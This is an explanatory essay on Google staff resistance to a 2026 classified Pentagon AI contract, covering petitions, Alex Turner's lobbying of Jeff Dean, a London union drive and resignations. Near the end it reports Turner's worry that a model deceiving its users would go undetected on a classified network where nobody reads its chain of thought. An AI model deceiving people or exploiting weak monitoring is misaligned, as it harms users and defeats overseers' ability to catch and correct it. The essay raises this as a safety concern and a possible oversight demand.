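The share of employees who supported the protest in 2026 was roughly a tenth of the 2018 share. The comparison is a little unfair to the 2026 organisers, because the Maven petition had been open for weeks before it reached 4,000 signatures, and the researcher who spoke to Nolan said many staff had never heard of the new letter or the deal. Many signers of the 2026 letter worked at Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini, and would be harder to replace than the average employee. Even so, Pichai had less reason to fear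 a general revolt than in 2018.

Google had rivals in both years, including Amazon and Microsoft, but by April 2026 OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted "any lawful use" terms for models that competed directly with Gemini. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Walker's memo shows that management used the other labs' deals to justify its own, but not that Google would have refused if the other labs had refused.

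The threat from the government was new. Officials criticised Google for leaving Maven, but it kept its other Pentagon work. The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 showed that refusing could bring a much heavier penalty. This may help explain why the limits Google reportedly proposed became a non-binding clause. But Google had dropped its weapons pledge a year before the Anthropic dispute, and Gemini was already running on GenAI.mil. Google was moving towards military work without being threatened, so fear of the Pentagon can explain the terms of the deal better than the decision to seek one.

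The claim that a worse job market has weakened employees rests mostly on opinion. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had reduced workers' influence, and that companies hoped AI might replace some engineers. The anonymous DeepMind researcher agreed. Neither offered evidence that anyone had declined to sign for fear of unemployment, although a third of the signers asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. The explanation is plausible for ordinary engineers, since Google cut about 12,000 jobs in January 2023, but it is less convincing for leading AI researchers, whom rival labs still compete to hire.

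Laura Nolan also said that Google learned from Maven to restrict internal communication and shut down many mailing lists and its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. This is also one former employee's account, but it fits with the 2019 guidelines and with how employees got their news. Word of Maven had spread on an internal mailing list, while in 2026 employees relied on outside news and private chats. They still collected hundreds of signatures, so the restrictions slowed organising without preventing it.

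In 2018 Google hid the Maven contract, but once employees found out about it, they could see what the work was. In 2026 the negotiations were public before Google signed, but the uses will stay secret, even from Google. Employees cannot leak those uses, so they are unlikely to get another round of damaging stories like the one that came just before Google announced its decision on Maven.

Employees in 2026 also had less ability to block military work by refusing to do it. In 2018, the Group of Nine could hold up classified work by refusing to build a feature it required. By 2026, Google was selling access to a finished commercial model, and no small team could have kept it from the Pentagon by refusing to work on it.

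### The drone contest

Google did turn down one piece of military work in 2026, withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest on 11 February. That was before the Anthropic ultimatum and more than two months before the April letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The headline of The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* places the withdrawal and the classified deal on the same day, but the withdrawal only became public that day.

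Google's reason for withdrawing from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest is uncertain. Bloomberg saw records that mention an internal ethics review before the decision but give the official reason as a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson said that the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about the review. UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a copy of Bloomberg's article, reports that some employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed, so not all staff pressure at Google is against military work.

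If the review did stop the bid, part of what the employees won in 2018 remained in place after the weapons pledge ended. A later stage of the contest covered everything from "launch to termination", so its purpose would have been obvious to a reviewer. Google defended the classified deal by saying it was providing access to its commercial models, not building special ones for the Pentagon. Under that distinction, reviewers can reject an obvious weapons project while approving a general model that the Pentagon could use for some of the same tasks.

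## What AI lab employees have concluded about using their influence

Several people who opposed Google's classified deal have since publicly explained what they tried and what they would do now. Some want to win over a few indispensable researchers, others want a union, and still others have decided to leave. Most of the detailed accounts come from people who resigned, partly because Google DeepMind's contracts restrict criticism of the company, so we know less about the reasoning of those who stayed.

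### Mass letters

Letters remain popular because signing one takes little effort, and a long list of names shows management that the objectors are not a fringe. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, more than 500 Google and OpenAI employees signed a joint letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their chief executives to stand with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The letter's title suggests the reasoning that the Pentagon, which had replaced Google on Maven easily enough, would have more trouble if the leading labs all refused together. But the signers could not commit their employers, and both companies signed deals with the Pentagon.

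The April letter to Pichai asked Google to refuse classified work. It also called on the company to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts in full and to set up a permanent ethics board, including employees, to evaluate military deals, according to Quartz (2026). Google could still grant the disclosure and ethics board requests after signing, which may be why the organisers fell back on transparency and oversight in May. There is no public sign that it has granted either.

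Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind who signed the letter, said management had mostly responded by encouraging staff to trust leaders to sign good contracts. "But it's all left very broad," she said, as quoted by The Next Web. Executives can learn from a letter what their staff think, but they risk little by ignoring it unless they expect the signers to take further action.

### Alex Turner's campaign

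Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, thought Google's executives had learned to withstand petitions, sit-ins and even mass resignations. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay he published in July, he argues that Google "would not care about 100 random research engineers quitting". In his view, AI projects depend on a few stars who are hard to replace, so he might need to persuade only ten people, or perhaps one.

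Turner had in mind Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini. Dean had publicly criticised the government's immigration enforcement, and in 2018 he had signed a pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Turner first approached him in February about Google's cloud sales to immigration agencies, then turned to the Pentagon deal when the government threatened Anthropic.

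Turner did not rely on a larger group because he thought Pichai could break one up without winning over every member. If several senior researchers threatened to leave together, Pichai could offer the most senior ones a retention bonus of, say, $15 million. Once a few accepted, the others would no longer know who was still committed, and each would conclude that leaving alone would achieve nothing. The bonus is Turner's hypothetical, and he does not say that Google made such an offer.

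Turner still wanted Dean to feel that colleagues supported him. In late February he posted about the Pentagon's demands in an internal discussion channel, and more than 125 people responded with a heart. He understood that Google discouraged organising through large channels, so he contacted those people privately and asked them to sign a petition to Dean. The press reported more than 100 signatures, while Turner says about 250 people signed within a day or two. Several senior employees also signalled that they would support Dean if he confronted Pichai.

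In March, after Turner approached him, Dean publicly signed an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders advise a court, for Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had organised the brief, and its signers were AI professionals who worked for Anthropic's competitors but considered its concerns legitimate. Turner recruited eight of the 18 signers from Google DeepMind. Google itself did not file a brief, although Microsoft did.

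The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of a contract again. Turner reasonably takes some credit for this, since he had recruited several of the signers. But the brief did not change Google's position, and the Pentagon signed with the company the following month.

Turner also wanted Dean to have something definite to ask for, because he expected Pichai to offer vague promises. He spent his holidays writing a 25-page proposal and had experts in military and surveillance law review it. Its contract language ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence.

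The proposal would also have created a seven-person review body, chosen by the chief scientist, with two seats for Google's cloud division. The body could have delayed a contract by at most ten days and would have advised only the chief scientist and Pichai. Pichai could have overruled it and still signed the classified deal, but an annual report to all AI employees would have disclosed any decision he made against its advice. To abolish the body, Google would have had to give notice and disclose any unresolved findings that the company had broken the rules.

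Turner met Dean for lunch on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has not disclosed the rest of the conversation. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Demis Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the deal before the end of April, without binding limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 p.m.

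All this is one participant's account. Turner guesses in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Dean never threatened to leave, because such a threat should have produced at least some binding terms. But outsiders don't know what Dean told Pichai in private. The Pentagon was refusing outside limits from everyone, so it might have insisted on the same contract whatever Dean said. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposal, but he thinks Google could then have turned down the deal.

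If Dean made no threat, the campaign did not test whether one star researcher can stop a contract. The plan was still fragile, because it depended entirely on a decision that Turner could not make for Dean.

Dean left Google in August 2026 to found a startup with three colleagues. Pichai tried over several meetings to keep them, which supports Turner's belief that the company badly wanted Dean to stay. Dean said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a startup, and no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon deal.

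Turner's readers mostly admired his effort, but some questioned his method. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Why I Left Google DeepMind* described his expectations as "bordering on outright naive" and said tech workers who want real leverage should look to unions.

### The union drive in London

Employees at Google DeepMind's London office are seeking union recognition. On 12 November 2026 the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body that resolves disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support to trigger a ballot on recognition. The law would require the company to respect the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. Earlier talks about voluntary recognition had gone badly. A union official said management had treated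 the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith from the outset.

On 1 December, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) described the vote as coming soon. It said the union would negotiate for 1,200 employees, while WIRED reported about 1,000. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported that a separate union, Prospect, can now recruit at Google's British offices because of a new law on workplace access.

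The organisers want an agreement that lets employees refuse projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that would let armed forces automate killing. Google DeepMind argues that, legally, employees may negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts to work on. This is a serious obstacle, because a British union that wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee gets a legal right to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless the employer agrees to more. A right to refuse projects would also do little for researchers who work on Gemini itself.

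A union would help with one problem Turner identified, because a ballot would show employees how many colleagues agreed with them. Liguori, who took part in the union effort before she resigned in October, also believes a strike would be powerful. She told Steinhorn that Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes", although she did not think one was close. She thinks AI regulation cannot succeed unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology develop first.

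Staff seem hard to replace. Steinhorn's sources said that attrition was a major concern for the company and that it had not laid anyone off in years. But Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reports that one current employee told the BBC there was "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers who could replace those who left. The organisers have another reason to hurry, because they want a union in place before companies can argue that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

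Liguori has already helped win a smaller concession. When she resigned, she disclosed a clause in her contract that barred her from criticising the company for life, and she broke it by speaking to the BBC. Google then removed the restriction on former staff from new employees' contracts but had not changed existing contracts by 5 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

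Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees. Researchers wanted the old contracts changed anyway, because a company can reverse a policy of not enforcing a clause. Steinhorn wrote that by 1 December Google was looking to amend those contracts retroactively. If it does, former employees will be freer to describe disputes that outsiders now hear about mostly through leaks.

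### Trust in leaders or binding rules

Hassabis has made the best-known case for relying on people inside the company. By his account, the agreement under which Google bought DeepMind in 2014 barred military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology. He later tried to give DeepMind a more independent legal structure, but Pichai refused. Hassabis came to think he should put the energy he had spent on formal safeguards into building trust with Google.

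*Why I Left Google DeepMind* quotes his biographer's interviews with him, in which he explained his reasoning. He expected a governance board to fail when a decision really mattered, and he thought principles written years in advance would probably rule out the wrong things. He thought someone involved in decision-making could help decide a safety question when it came up. Asked separately about military work, he said the world had become more dangerous and Google needed to work with governments because democratic values might not win out.

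He has a point about rules written in advance, since Google's 2018 weapons pledge arguably did not cover Maven, the project that prompted it.

Turner replies that an executive faces the same pressure as a governance board, with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares, have friends among their colleagues, and want to believe their company is doing good. He also asks what Hassabis's position achieved in April, when the deal gave objecting employees no binding concessions. Turner allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot check this, which makes it harder to ask staff to trust private influence.

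Google's withdrawal from the drone contest suggests that its internal review sometimes matters. But Turner points out that Google cannot weigh the benefits and harms of uses it never learns about. Google has also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which is run by Kent Walker, who defended the Pentagon deal. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the move will reduce the team's access and independence.

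Turner concludes that society "cannot rely on ethics-motivated people standing firm". He wants binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that a company cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. DeepMind's history shows why contracts alone may not be enough. The 2014 agreement between DeepMind and its buyer, Google, did not keep DeepMind's technology from military customers. Turner's proposal also relied on the chief scientist to choose the review body, and the chief scientist he had in mind left Google within five months.

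A law would apply no matter who held which job. But one LessWrong commenter thought a ban on developing autonomous weapons, backed by large fines, was not politically viable for now. The commenter also doubted that a government could sue a company merely for changing its mind about a voluntary principle. Employees who think only legislation will work therefore face a long wait.

### Leaving or staying

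Since Google signed the classified deal, at least four people have left over its military work or said they would. Turner's last day was 9 June. He had no new job and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, also announced that he would leave. He described himself as a pacifist and objected that top managers were "just" deciding such matters without internal debate, according to *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). He planned to work out his notice until August but immediately stop any AI work that might fall under the deal. He acknowledged that, unlike many of his colleagues, he had a tenured academic post to fall back on.

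Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, and Liguori resigned in October. Liguori had first worked at Google DeepMind on AI to route electricity more efficiently. Biddle reports that she stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter, she told colleagues she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society".

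All four announced their departures after Google had signed the deal. In 2018, about a dozen employees resigned while Google was still deciding whether to renew its Maven contract, so executives could hope to prevent more resignations by ending the work. By June 2026, resigning could no longer prevent the deal, though it could still punish Google for signing or warn the company about the next one.

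For some who left, this did not matter because they did not want to take part. Turner thinks the duty is stronger for people who signed the 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, including Dean and Hassabis. He says they should explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or quit. He argues that if they stay and say nothing, companies and governments will learn that they can ignore such people's future commitments. Turner rejects the possible defense that supplying a general model is not the same as supporting autonomous weapons, because Google gave up its power to restrict how the Pentagon uses the model.

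On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, who had backed the Maven protesters in 2018, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. Turner had criticised Bengio for saying nothing publicly when the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic in February 2026.

The main objection to leaving is its effect on the company. A Google DeepMind employee told the BBC that many motivated people might go and that newcomers could replace them, in "a changing of the guard". Each resignation also removes a likely supporter of the next petition, and Liguori will not be able to vote in the union ballot she helped bring about. But she could hardly have attacked Google on the BBC and kept her job, and Steinhorn says Liguori's campaign is why Google is considering changing the contracts of people who stayed.

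Whether to stay or leave probably depends on what an employee can do inside the company. Someone who can delay a contract or see its terms has a reason to stay at least until the company decides. An engineer who has raised objections through every available channel and heard nothing back has less reason to stay, unless a union gives them a new channel.

### From military contracts to AI safety

Maven's opponents had an unusually clear target, a specific contract with an expiry date. They could ask Google to stop work on it, and everyone could later see whether it had. Employees who think their lab is developing AI too fast or too carelessly rarely have any of these advantages. No contract comes up for renewal, and a lab can promise to take more care without changing anything that outsiders could check.

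Biddle contrasts Liguori, who objected to her employer's current practices, with the wave of researchers who have quit because they fear AI might someday turn against humanity. Kirsch raised both kinds of concern, telling the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military and classified uses and for developing "artificial superintelligence safely in the future".

Turner worries that a model trying to deceive its users would be harder to catch on a classified network, where it might have access to important people and systems. Developers can look for signs of deception in a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working out an answer. Google's staff cannot read that reasoning on a classified network, and Turner expects that by default the military will not have trained people reading it either. He is partly guessing about how the Pentagon runs Gemini. But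 his worry could become a demand about as specific as the one over Maven, for example that Google not supply models to classified networks without trained people to monitor them.

Other safety demands would hurt a company's business much more. Google could give up Maven and continue with nearly all of its business, whereas a lab that slowed its development of new models would hold back its main product while competitors continued. Employees would need far more leverage to win such a slowdown, and probably support from staff at rival labs. The joint letter of 2026 shows that such support exists, but it did not bind the companies.

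Employees who protest over AI safety have one advantage over the Maven protesters. Critics in 2018 could say that engineers were interfering with defence policy, which elected officials are supposed to decide. But company executives mostly set the pace of AI development, so employees who challenge it are not overruling voters. These employees may also know more about the risks than any regulator does.

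Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the safety community should stop pursuing commitments from companies. He wanted it to build systems for expert oversight, speed up AI governance and do practical research instead. He thought the bigger challenge was putting safety work into practice within an AI company's competing constraints, which is a job for employees who stay. He said this before the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, so he was not commenting on the protests that followed.

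Unions might also take up safety. One Google DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more worried about human extinction than about military contracts, and that this might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. The same person said that some Anthropic employees were interested in organising, partly over who would control the company. Unions are still rare in the industry. Only 3.7 per cent of American workers in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, and many have share options that give them a stake in their employer's growth.
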